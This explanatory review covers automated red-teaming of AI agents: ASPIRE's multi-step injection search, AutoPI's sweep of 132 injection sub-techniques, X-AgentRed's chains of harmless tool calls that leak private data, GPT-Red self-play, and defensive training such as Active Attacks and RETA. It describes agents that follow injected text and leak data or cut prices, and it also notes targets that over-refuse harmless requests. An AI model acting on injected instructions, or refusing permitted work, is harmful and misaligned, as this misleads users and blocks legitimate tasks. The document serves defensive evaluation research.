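Exploiting alone succeeded slightly more often than exploring but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. If the two runs made the same number of tests, exploring found nearly four times as many unique vulnerabilities per success. On its own, however, the Exploit expert could work only on candidates from the initial mapping, so the short starting list partly explains why it found only 24 vulnerabilities.

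ASPIRE did better on both measures when it used both experts. This makes sense, because the Explore expert finds partial successes that the Exploit expert can complete. But the size of the gain is uncertain. If each expert kept its quota of eight tests per round, the run with both had twice as many tests as the others, which would have been enough to find some more vulnerabilities. The extra tests couldn't explain the higher ASR per attempt, though, because that doesn't rise just because a run is longer.

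Removing the map lowered the ASR to exactly 0% on all seven agents. He and colleagues conclude that a language model can't find multi-step attacks without the map. A drop this complete may not support that conclusion, because the Explore expert's instructions require every new proposal to name a path on the map, so removing it probably broke the procedure as well as taking away its guidance. Replacing the two experts with one general-purpose model, which still had the map, lowered the ASR on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 34.7%.

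Three rival attackers scored between 0% and 0.7% on the same target. The gap between their scores and ASPIRE's exaggerates how much better ASPIRE searches. The two published rivals had to achieve fixed goals during fixed user tasks, whereas ASPIRE could choose a goal that looked achievable and also write the user's request. A request to go through the calendar and handle any follow-ups gives the agent a reason to act on whatever it finds there. The failures ASPIRE found are still real, but some depend on users who delegate that broadly.

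Coverage was much better at the start of the paths than at the end, so counting only entry points would overstate it. Across both sets of agents, ASPIRE's successful attacks went through all 27 entry points and 60 of the 61 tools that read content. They reached 25 of the 27 action tools in AgentDojo but only 27 of the 63 in AgentDyn, where an action often has several preconditions.

The model that runs the experts also affects how evenly the confirmed vulnerabilities are spread across consequences. On AgentDyn, the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a higher ASR per attempt than Gemini 3.7 Flash (42.3% against 37.8%), but its confirmed vulnerabilities were concentrated on fewer consequences. Their entropy was 0.59, compared with 0.90 for the larger model, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly even spread. Neither attacker was trained with reinforcement learning during the search, so an attacker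 can concentrate on a few consequences even without it.

He and colleagues also give a cost in model usage for each confirmed vulnerability.

| Attacker model | Cost on AgentDojo | Cost on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.23 | $0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.34 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.69 | $1.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.51 | $2.00 |

These costs are averages over a run, and the next vulnerability will usually cost more than the average because the attacker finds the easy ones first. The attacker with the lowest cost per vulnerability had half the success rate of Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentDojo, so it may miss vulnerabilities that Gemini 3.7 Flash would find.

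The choice of measure changed which defence looked best. Of three defences that He and colleagues added to the target, PI-Guard lowered the ASR most, from 52.4% to 42.0% on AgentDojo, and reduced the number of unique vulnerabilities from 96 to 84. MELON lowered the ASR on AgentDojo only to 51.0%, but reduced the number of unique vulnerabilities to 78. All six injection methods still worked against every defence.

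### AutoPI's sweep through a list of techniques

ASPIRE varies the whole attack path, whereas *AutoPI* searches only the ways to build the injected text, but does so thoroughly. The benchmark fixes the user's task, the attacker's goal and the injection point, so researchers can compare strategies on identical scenarios, which ASPIRE's freely chosen goals do not allow.

The techniques come from PIAtlas, a list by the same two researchers. It has 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques in six classes, which include imitating the format of a trusted message, disguising the text, social pressure and fictional framing. The classification does not depend on where an injection enters or what it is for, so the same technique can serve any goal.

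The full version of the attack first tries a seed, a ready-made injection from the benchmark. Then a language model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using the definition and an example from the list. Finally, the model rewrites each failed injection three times. For each rewrite, it receives a judge model's diagnosis of why the last version failed, for instance because the agent treated the text as data and ignored it, but no suggested fix. Each rewrite must use the original sub-technique, so the refinement can't switch to one that works better elsewhere. The total is 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario.

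A second strategy skips the list and spends every attempt after the first on rewriting the seed.

### The trade at 529 attempts

The main test used 949 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, a current open-weight model, and the same model wrote the injections. Both strategies stopped working on a scenario after the first success.

| Strategy, up to 529 attempts | ASR per scenario | Techniques with a success |
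|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the seed | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Sweep the list, then refine | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

This is the cleanest measurement of the trade-off between success and coverage, because both sides use the same attacker, judge, target and attempt limit. The sweep broke about 230 fewer scenarios but found 11 more working techniques.

The seed broke 98 scenarios unchanged, so its rewrites started close to an effective attack, and 99% of this strategy's successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques. All 20 techniques the strategy used had appeared by attempt 100, while the sweep had used 24 by then and eventually reached 31. More attempts would have raised the first strategy's ASR a little, but probably not its coverage.

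The sweep broke few scenarios that the seed rewrites couldn't. With slightly more attempts for the seed rewrites, the two strategies together broke 670 scenarios, about 23 more than the rewrites alone. A rewritten seed could also break about 94% of the scenarios that the sweep broke. The sweep helps a tester little in finding out which tasks are unsafe, but a lot in finding out how they can go wrong.

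The trade-off between ASR and coverage also depends on having a good seed. IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark with 41 scenarios that include coding and computer use, has no ready-made seed. The researchers reused the AgentDojo seed, which broke none of the scenarios. After 529 attempts, rewriting that seed had broken 12 scenarios and the sweep had broken 14. The sweep covered four of the six classes, and rewriting covered three. A difference of two scenarios is tiny, but rewriting clearly had no large ASR advantage here.

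Stopping at the first success probably makes the sweep's coverage look smaller than it is. The sweep tries the most promising techniques first and disguised text near the end, so a late technique is tried only in scenarios where all the earlier ones failed. In the earlier calculation with 400 attempts, the tester dropped a strategy once it had succeeded and moved on to the others. AutoPI instead drops the scenario and starts the next one with the same techniques, including those that have already worked many times. A tester who cared only about coverage could skip the proven techniques and avoid many attempts.

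### Attackers trained in advance

*AutoPI* compares these strategies with three recent attackers designed to make attacks succeed. Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against progressively harder targets. PIMiner prepares a library of strategies, here using AgentDojo scenarios and the same target. AutoDojo needs no training and uses a language model to improve its injections during the attack.

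Some attackers can use far more compute per attempt than others, so the ASRs below limit each attacker's total compute, including training, to what the full sweep used. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which the rivals had more compute than this limit. The fourth column shows the average number of techniques in 98 randomly drawn successes.

| Attacker | ASR per scenario | Techniques found, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
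|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, sweep and refine | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 |

AutoDojo isn't in the table because it doesn't support the hardest of the four AgentDojo agents. On the other three, it broke 62.2% of scenarios with about three times its share of computing, while the full sweep broke 73.6%. AutoDojo found 21 techniques.

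Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but its attacks were much more alike, and over 99% of them claimed some authority. The sweep found more techniques in its 230 successes than any single rival found in up to 788. Together, the three rivals found 28 techniques, including three that the full sweep never got to work. Several different greedy attackers can therefore cover many techniques together. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer settled on different strategies in different training runs.

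At equal numbers of successes, the full sweep's lead over PIMiner falls from nine techniques to 2.5, partly because 98 of the sweep's successes are the unchanged seed. When the researchers excluded the scenarios where the seed succeeds and drew 132 successes from each attacker, the sweep's successes used 26.0 techniques and PIMiner's used 20.8.

With very few successes, PIMiner instead covers more techniques than the full sweep. On IPI Arena, eight successes contained an average of 16.9 different techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for the sweep. PIMiner's attacks there combine about five techniques each, while the sweep's usually have one or two. On AgentDojo, the sweep covers more techniques only from 60 successes onwards.

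A label shows that a technique is present in an attack's text, but not that the attack needed it to succeed. The sweep's successful injections had a median length of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for Climbing the Hill. The longer attacks had much more room for techniques that contributed nothing, so the technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill are probably more inflated than the sweep's. The deletion test suggested earlier for Wen and colleagues' trivia questions would settle which techniques the attacks needed.

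### Is the coverage score circular?

AutoPI uses PIAtlas both to write its attacks and to measure their coverage, so an attacker could score high by matching the labels in PIAtlas without producing any real variety. The researchers ran several checks for this problem.

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each successful text without being told which attacker wrote it. A technique counted if at least two calls agreed on it, regardless of which technique the attack was supposed to use. Of the 132 labelled successes from the sweep itself, only 73% showed the intended sub-technique, so the labels didn't simply repeat the instructions, and scoring by intended sub-technique would have been wrong for about a quarter of these attacks.

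Another check measured diversity without using the list. The researchers replaced each attack's goal with placeholders, so that embeddings would reflect how the attack worked rather than its goal, and calculated Vendi scores. In samples of 98 successes, the full sweep and PIMiner tied at 9.7 with one embedding model, and PIMiner led with another. Without the scenarios that the seed breaks, the sweep led with both models, by 14.9 to 10.1 with the first.

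These checks make it unlikely that the wider coverage is just an effect of the labelling. But they support a smaller lead than 31 techniques to 22, and they don't show that PIAtlas divides attacks in the best way. Nobody has run AutoPI with a different list. The provider's safety filter also blocked many of the labelling calls, so the researchers had to leave out 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of those from Climbing the Hill. This may have hidden a few of these rivals' rare techniques.

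### Computing per attempt and per result

The researchers estimated how much computing each attempt used on their own hardware, including a share of the computing used for training. A GPU-second is one second of work by one graphics processor.

| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt |
|---|---|
| AutoPI | 0.6 |
| AutoDojo | 2.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | at least 4.7 |
| PIMiner | 14.5 |

Each PIMiner attempt takes a lot of compute because its attacker writes about ten thousand tokens. Once trained, Climbing the Hill needs only 1.8 GPU-seconds per attempt, but training took an estimated 78 GPU-hours. On the same budget, the full sweep got 529 attempts per scenario, Climbing the Hill got 41, and PIMiner got 32.

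The full sweep and the seed rewrites use the least compute per attempt, but the sweep uses the most per broken scenario because so many of its attempts fail. Dividing each run's compute by the number of scenarios it broke gives about 210 GPU-seconds for rewriting the seed, 230 for Climbing the Hill, 340 for PIMiner and 450 for the full sweep.

Its advantage is coverage. The sweep without refinement reached 26 techniques in about 29 GPU-hours, and refinement added five more in another 67. Climbing the Hill needed at least 141 GPU-hours to reach 21 techniques, and PIMiner needed over 220 to reach 22. A tester who mainly wants to know which techniques work could stop before refinement, because the sweep took about one GPU-hour per technique and refinement took about 13 for each one it added.

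### Few successes against the strongest target

The researchers also attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model and the most robust target they tried, on 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The seed alone succeeded in four scenarios. The full sweep and rewriting the seed each succeeded in six, and Climbing the Hill and PIMiner each succeeded in five.

*AutoPI* describes this as an attack success rate 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. The 20% comes from six successes against five, and the 50% from six against AutoDojo's four on the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo supports. With six successes in 97, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the results don't show which attacker is best.

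The coverage figures have the same weakness. The sweep's six successes cover nine techniques from five classes, compared with seven techniques from four classes for Climbing the Hill. But four of the six are in scenarios that the unchanged seed could break, so only two are evidence of what the search added. Both strategies failed on about 94% of scenarios, which reflects well on the target. The trade-off measured on Qwen may therefore differ on a model that resists most techniques, where a sweep uses nearly all its attempts to confirm that techniques fail. The researchers couldn't afford to test larger models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

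### X-AgentRed and chains of harmless actions

Some harmful paths need no injected instruction. In one example from *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to sort out a customer's disputed bill and send the billing team a summary. The agent collects the customer's details from payment, order and ticket systems and posts them to a Slack channel that an outside collections company can also read. Each action looks reasonable, but together they leak private information.

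X-AgentRed searches for such chains among 914 tools from 30 simulated services. A language model lists what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it could do. If a change made by one tool can supply what another needs, the program draws an arrow from the first to the second. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share one.

To build a test, the program starts with a tool that could cause a chosen harm and follows the arrows backwards at random, for up to 12 tools. The language model then turns the chain into a harmless user request and a starting situation. The arrows reduce the number of five-tool chains that could end at any given tool from about 700 billion to roughly a million, because there are only 29,367 arrows, or about 32 for each tool.

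After a success, the program keeps the steps that caused the harm and replaces the other tools with their neighbours on the graph. After a failure, it looks for a missing precondition and rebuilds the earlier steps to supply it.

Jung and colleagues compared this method with STAC, which uses a language model to combine harmless tool calls into harmful chains, and TRACE, which splits a harmful task into smaller ones. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four target models. The ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios in which two judge models both confirmed harm, and tool coverage is the share of the 914 tools that the target used at least once.

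| Method | ASR per scenario | Tool coverage | Different tools per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 19.2% | 41.5% | 13.1 |
| STAC | 10.5% | 13.9% | 4.6 |
| TRACE | 2.7% | 23.7% | 2.0 |

X-AgentRed came first on both success and coverage for every target, from Claude Opus 4.8 (7.6% ASR) to GLM-5.2 (31.6%).

### Why the trade-off vanished

The most important reason is that the comparison is between different methods. The AgentDojo experiment changed only the strategy, so every attempt used for variety was one fewer for the best technique. Jung and colleagues compared their method with two others that may be weaker, and a better attacker can score higher on both ASR and coverage, as AutoPI's sweep did against AutoDojo. To measure the trade-off between the two for X-AgentRed, someone would have to compare it with a greedy version of itself.

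Part of that comparison already exists. Scenarios that varied an earlier success caused harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for new random chains and 15.5% for repaired failures. Staying near known successes therefore raised the success rate. Jung and colleagues don't give the coverage for each kind of scenario, but their method may well involve the trade-off.

The coverage measure is also looser than the ones used for ASPIRE and AutoPI, because a tool counts even if the scenario caused no harm. Longer scenarios therefore raise coverage almost automatically. X-AgentRed used 2.8 times as many different tools per scenario as STAC, and its total coverage was three times as high. It also spread its use more evenly, with the ten most common tools making up 24% of tool use, compared with 43% for STAC. But these figures measure how much of the system the tests touched, not how many ways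 it can fail. Among the successful chains, overlap in tools was low for all three methods, and X-AgentRed didn't always have the lowest.

The methods didn't get equal effort either. Preparing each scenario took 22 model calls for X-AgentRed, 55 for STAC and 103 for TRACE, not counting the calls for running and judging the tests. STAC reused the same 250 scenarios for all four targets, while X-AgentRed adapted to each target. Every result comes from a single run.

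The number of harmful scenarios also depends heavily on the judges. Accepting a verdict from either judge, instead of requiring both, would raise X-AgentRed's ASR by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the target. Jung and colleagues required both verdicts for all three methods, and the ranking of the methods holds under that rule. The rate at which these agents cause harm on such chains is much less certain.

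### Holding the attacker to one technique

A broad search can also miss how weak a target is against a single technique. *AutoPI* cites an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts at each of a set of tool-use scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attacks in 60% of the scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker could use only turn injection, which disguises the injected text as a separate turn in the conversation.

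The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios, although it was also free to use turn injection, which alone could break 64%. It therefore missed available attacks that would have worked on at least 24% of the scenarios. It may have tried turn injection too rarely or stopped using it after a few failures.

Rₜ is the share of scenarios that the target survives when the attacker is limited to technique t. The target is weakest against the technique with the lowest Rₜ. A test that leaves out some techniques can overestimate this minimum but not underestimate it. The Google result shows that a test that allows every technique can also overestimate it if the search makes too few attempts with the technique the target is weakest against.

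According to *AutoPI*, Google rewards its automated red-teamer for finding new manipulation techniques, not for rewording old ones. This reward should uncover more techniques. But a technique stops being new once it has worked, so the reward doesn't ensure that each one is tried enough times to show how much damage it can do.

Giving all 34 PIAtlas techniques 150 attempts each would take 5,100 attempts per scenario. At AutoPI's 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, that is about 51 GPU-minutes for one scenario and 800 GPU-hours for all 949. A plan that needs less computing is to run through the list once, pick the few techniques that succeed most often, and give each of them the full 150 attempts on a sample of scenarios.

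## Training the target on varied attacks

The methods described so far mostly change how the attacker searches and leave the target unchanged. A developer can also train the target to refuse the attacks found so far. Those attacks then stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. Developers usually train on the attacks anyway to repair the failures, so getting this variety may take little extra work. It's less clear whether training on varied attacks also makes the target safer.

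### How repairs redirect the attacker

In the earlier example, a strong attack has a reward of 0.9 and a weak one has a reward of 0.3. An attacker that maximises expected reward writes only the strong one. If the developer trains the target until the strong attack's reward falls to 0.01, this attacker switches to the weak attack, even though its objective hasn't changed. A proportional sampler also shifts towards the weak attack, writing it about 97% of the time (0.3/0.31) instead of 25%.

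This resembles the strategy in the 400-attempt calculation that drops each kind of attack after its first success, except that nobody has to name the kinds. Which attacks get dropped depends on what the target learns to refuse. A slight paraphrase still works if the target learns to refuse only one wording, but if it learns to refuse a whole subject, it also blocks attacks that nobody has tried yet, along with harmless questions.

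An attacker that has already narrowed may not be able to switch to a different attack. If it almost never writes the weak attack, then once the strong one fails, whole groups of attacks score zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Light training of the target may also not be enough, since in Tava's runs it delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

### Active Attacks: repair the target, restart the attacker

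*Active Attacks* deals with a narrowed attacker by restarting it after every repair. It builds on the GFlowNet method of Lee, Kim and colleagues, with a small Qwen2.5 model as the attacker and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. A run has five rounds, and each goes like this:

1. **Attack.** The attacker writes prompts, the target replies, and the judge scores the replies.
2. **Storage.** The program puts every prompt and its score in a temporary buffer. It also copies the successful prompts into a permanent collection.
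3. **Attacker training.** The attacker trains on the buffer with the trajectory-balance loss. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the round ends.
4. **Repair.** The target, under instructions to refuse, writes a refusal to each prompt in the collection. The program then trains the target on these refusals.
5. **Restart.** The program resets the attacker to its starting model and empties the buffer. The next round begins against the repaired target.

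At the end, a final attacker learns to imitate the prompts collected in all five rounds.

To compare methods, the researchers took 1,024 prompts from each and trained a separate copy of the target to refuse each set. They then attacked each copy with prompts from every method. The table gives ASR per attempt, averaged over four small targets with three runs each.

| Prompts used to train the target | ASR of GFlowNet attacks | ASR of Active Attacks |
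|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 89% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 37% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Targets trained on GFlowNet prompts still failed on more than a quarter of the prompts from Active Attacks, while targets trained on Active Attacks prompts failed on almost none of the prompts they were tested on. Every method supplied the same number of training prompts, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the difference. Success per attempt doesn't explain it either, because the untrained targets failed slightly less often on the prompts from Active Attacks than on those from the GFlowNet. The greater variety of the Active Attacks prompts is a likely reason. The prompts from its later rounds may also have been more useful for training, because they had worked on a target that already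 refused the earlier ones.

The paper's best-known figures, 31.28% and 0.07%, differ by a factor of more than 400. Both come from one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 31.28% has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across runs. Averaged over all four targets, the ratio is about 120. Such ratios are very sensitive to their small denominators.

Training the attacker took 22 hours 34 minutes, and the repairs added only 1 hour 18 minutes, or 5.8%. All the attackers trained by reinforcement learning made the same number of queries, so the restarts divided the query budget into shorter runs without adding attempts.

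The researchers measured variety by how often two prompts fall into different harm categories. This revealed a loss of variety that barely showed up in embedding distance. In the printed examples, the GFlowNet attacker repeatedly asks how to find out where someone lives, in slightly different words, while the examples from Active Attacks cover six of the judge's 11 categories. Diversity rose with each round and levelled off after five. Most of these prompts are direct questions, though, so they vary much more in subject than in technique.

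The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of repairing the target from the effect of restarting the attacker. Five fresh attackers might have found different attacks against an unchanged target too, as Wen and colleagues' separate training runs did.

A more serious doubt is whether the trained target over-refuses. One of the printed attacks is a question about the treatment for tetanus, and a target trained to refuse such questions may block more attacks because it refuses more of everything. The trained target's scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but those tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless questions. The same doubt applies to the otherwise impressive result that nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, blocked 97% to 99% of attacks after training on prompts found on the small Qwen model.

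### GPT-Red: self-play against several targets

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a far larger system built at OpenAI. GPT-Red is an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection. It started from GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent products. The method is self-play, in which the attacker and several targets learn at the same time:

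1. The program picks a task and one of the targets.
2. It chooses something that an outsider could plausibly edit, such as one tool response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules, for example by editing something out of bounds.
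5. The target continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Both then update.

This loop runs without restarts. In a controlled run, the attacker's success rate dropped when the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, so the attacker doesn't seem to have forgotten its old attacks.

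In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary runs with a single changing target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. They give no figures, but this agrees with Tava's result. To keep the attacks varied, they added more targets, especially ones highly robust to different attacks.

A simple case shows why this should help. Suppose one target resists stories but fails on translations, and another does the reverse. An attacker that always writes stories succeeds half the time. An attacker that tests each target before choosing a technique can succeed every time, so training rewards it for keeping both techniques.

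The reward that Wallace and colleagues describe has no term for novelty, so any variety in the attacks has to come from the mix of targets and tasks. They read the attacks and found them strongly diverse even within a single task, but they didn't count techniques. They also trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen targets and tried the attacks found on each one against the other eight. Wallace and colleagues take the fact that the attacks didn't always transfer as evidence of different strategies, but a single strategy worded differently for each target could give the same result.

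### GPT-Red against people and a frozen model

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. According to the company's July announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human red-teamers in 13%.

When a frozen GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, it did about as well as people. It did considerably better when it could test and revise its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from repeated access to the target, and part from its training. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

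A second test suggests that the training matters most on hard tasks. GPT-Red and the frozen GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but the frozen model then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In a live trial, GPT-Red got an AI agent that runs a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

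OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's own message, succeeded against the resulting GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. The model failed much more often on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with several whole datasets and all of agentic coding. Between 11% and just under 50% of the attacks in these tests succeeded. Errors in the labels may account for some of the failures, but the gap is a reason not to judge a target by the attacks it trained on.

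The training worked very well against one class of attack, discovered by an early GPT-Red, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5% of these attacks on a hard benchmark, and GPT-5.6 resisted 96%. Finding a new class is therefore valuable because developers can then train against it, but this result doesn't show that training on many classes protects a target from one that nobody has found.

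### Does variety itself protect the target?

A target trained on varied attacks may become more robust because of the variety, but also because the attacks are more numerous, stronger, or aimed at its current weaknesses. GPT-Red's results don't separate these causes. In one experiment, targets trained by self-play resisted unfamiliar direct injections better than targets trained against a frozen attacker. But the self-play attacker was learning throughout, so its attacks were probably stronger as well as more varied.

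Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have the same difficulty in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and had it play both attacker and target. Its attacks were 21.8% more varied, by an embedding measure, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. As a target, it failed on 54% of the jailbreaks in one benchmark, compared with 70% for a model trained on a fixed set of prompts. When both models also trained on ordinary conversations, the rates fell to 24% and 43%.

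Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the model without the private reasoning it normally does before each move. This version wrote the least varied attacks of all, yet it failed on only 6% of the same jailbreaks. It also complied with 47% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 81% for the full version, so over-refusal may account for much of its apparent safety.

### A training set clustered on two templates

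In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training attacks are too alike. (They are a different group from the one that built ASPIRE.) They trained an agent based on Qwen3-4B on fixed templates plus attacks generated by RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues' attacker. The RL-Hammer attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the agent's ASR on InjecAgent, a family of attacks it hadn't seen, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

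The 25.7% rate is for the model before any defensive training, so the rise of 21 failures in 420 cases reflects the whole training run, including the fixed templates. It does not show that adding clustered attacks made the agent weaker.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, InjecAgent | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| ASR, average of five unseen families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| ASR per scenario, adaptive genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
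| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Training on the clustered set reduced ASR on average, but it protected the agent unevenly and made it considerably worse at ordinary work. To tell whether the RL-Hammer attacks helped or hurt, we would need the same figures for an agent trained in the same way on the fixed templates alone.

### Rewarding strategies that are not yet in the dictionary

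He and colleagues then built RETA, a defence that trains on more varied attacks. Its attacker earns a diversity reward for strategies that a learned dictionary can't yet explain. The reward works like this:

1. A language model reads each injection and writes a short explanation of its strategy, which an embedding model turns into a vector x.
2. The program approximates x as a mix of a few of the dictionary's 32 components. If the columns of V are the components and z holds their weights, it minimises ½‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes most of them to zero.
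3. A judge model reads descriptions of the chosen components and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the injection. A rating of s earns a diversity reward of 1 − (s − 1)/4, so a fully explained attack earns nothing.
4. Every 50 training steps, the program relearns the dictionary, adding successful strategies that had ratings of 1 or 2. Repeating them then earns less.

Padding should increase the reward less when the reward compares explanations of the attacks instead of their text. Adding a trivia question then helps the attacker only if the language model wrongly treats the question as part of the strategy.

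To test the diversity reward, He and colleagues split attacker training into five phases and trained a fresh copy of the target on each phase's attacks. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) against each copy on ChatInject, another unseen attack family. With the diversity reward, ASR fell from 50% for the copy trained on first-phase attacks to 20% for the copy trained on last-phase attacks. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%.

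The downward trend is encouraging, but much of the drop comes from the very poor first phase. The final figures differ by only five points, and the attacker without a diversity reward had already reached 20% in its first phase.

In a larger comparison, He and colleagues trained one agent only on fixed templates and another on attacks from the diversity-seeking attacker. The attack success rate on unseen families was 26.0% for the first agent and 4.2% for the second. Under genetic search, it was 50.0% for the first and 17.5% for the second. The second agent did much better, but its training attacks also came from a trained attacker and had already succeeded against the original model, so the two training sets differed in more than variety.

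One result even suggests that variety may matter less than what the target learns to do with each attack. He and colleagues went back to the agent trained on the clustered attacks and added examples of reasoning to its training. Before using a tool, the agent had to check whether the action followed from the user's request. Genetic search then succeeded in 27.5% of scenarios, down from 40.0%, and ASR on unseen families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. (The paper prints identical figures on the unseen families for this agent and the one trained on varied attacks, so one of the entries may be a copying error.)

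The finished version of RETA combines varied attacks, this reasoning and separate rewards for safety and for completing the user's task. Its ASR per scenario averaged 2.9% over six adaptive attacks, compared with 12.5% for the best rival defence. But it completed the user's task in 56% of the attacked scenarios, compared with 69% for the rival.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies changes the variety of the training attacks while holding their number and strength fixed. *Active Attacks* comes closest. Lee, Kim and colleagues also trained targets on equal numbers of attacks and got better protection from their more varied set, but their sets came from attackers of very different strength. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow range explains why the target trained alongside it did poorly on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They suggest training on more diverse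 attacks but haven't tested this.

A cleaner experiment would start with a large pool of attacks that all succeed against the same original target. Researchers would label each attack's technique and draw two training sets of 900 attacks, one with 300 examples of each of three techniques and the other with 30 examples of each of 30 techniques. The sets should match in subject, length and average ASR against the original target. The researchers would then train several copies of the target on each set and test them on techniques that appear in neither.

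The varied set might not work better. It contains only a tenth as many examples of each of the three shared techniques, which may be too few for the target to learn to resist them. If the target learns a separate pattern for each technique, variety helps mainly with techniques in the training set and similar ones. Wide coverage could still help with new attacks if they recombine old techniques, as He and colleagues say later jailbreaks often do. If the target can learn a general rule, such as checking each action against the user's request, a few techniques might be enough to teach it.

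The choice of techniques for the narrow set could determine the result, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several choices. They would also need to test every copy on harmless requests that resemble attacks, because a target that refuses everything would score perfectly on the attacks.

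## Rare responses to a fixed prompt

A target that has learned to refuse an attack may still comply occasionally. Because the target samples each token at random from the probabilities it assigns, the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In the earlier notation, the prompt x is fixed and f(x), the probability that the target fails on it, is small. A tester may want to find these rare responses or to estimate how often they occur, and the two tasks need different methods.

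### Why a single response can look safe

Many safety tests send each prompt once and use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Suppose a target begins with a refusal 97% of the time and with a helpful answer 3% of the time. Greedy decoding produces the refusal every time, so repeating the test never reveals the helpful answer. A single random sample also produces a refusal 97% of the time. But if 10,000 people each send the prompt once with random sampling, about 300 of them get the answer.

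Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests miss. They sent each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with random sampling. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Target | Greedy decoding | 10,000 random draws |
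|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

As with coverage, a single false alarm is enough to count a request, and a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on most requests. But on Olmo, the judge flagged nothing for 82% of requests, which would be extremely unlikely at that error rate. False alarms therefore probably explain only a small part of the higher figures, unless the judge errs much more often on the other models' refusals.

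### Diverse population sampling

The obvious way to find a rare response is to keep drawing, but most draws repeat the same refusal. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, try to avoid paying for those repeats. Their method, progressive diverse population sampling, starts many responses and finishes only a varied few. To get 16 finished responses, it works like this:

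1. The target begins 1,024 responses to the same prompt and stops each after 64 tokens.
2. The program keeps a varied set of 256 and discards the rest.
3. The target extends these by 64 tokens, and the program keeps 64.
4. The target extends these by 128 tokens, and the program keeps 16.
5. The target finishes the 16 with up to 256 more tokens.

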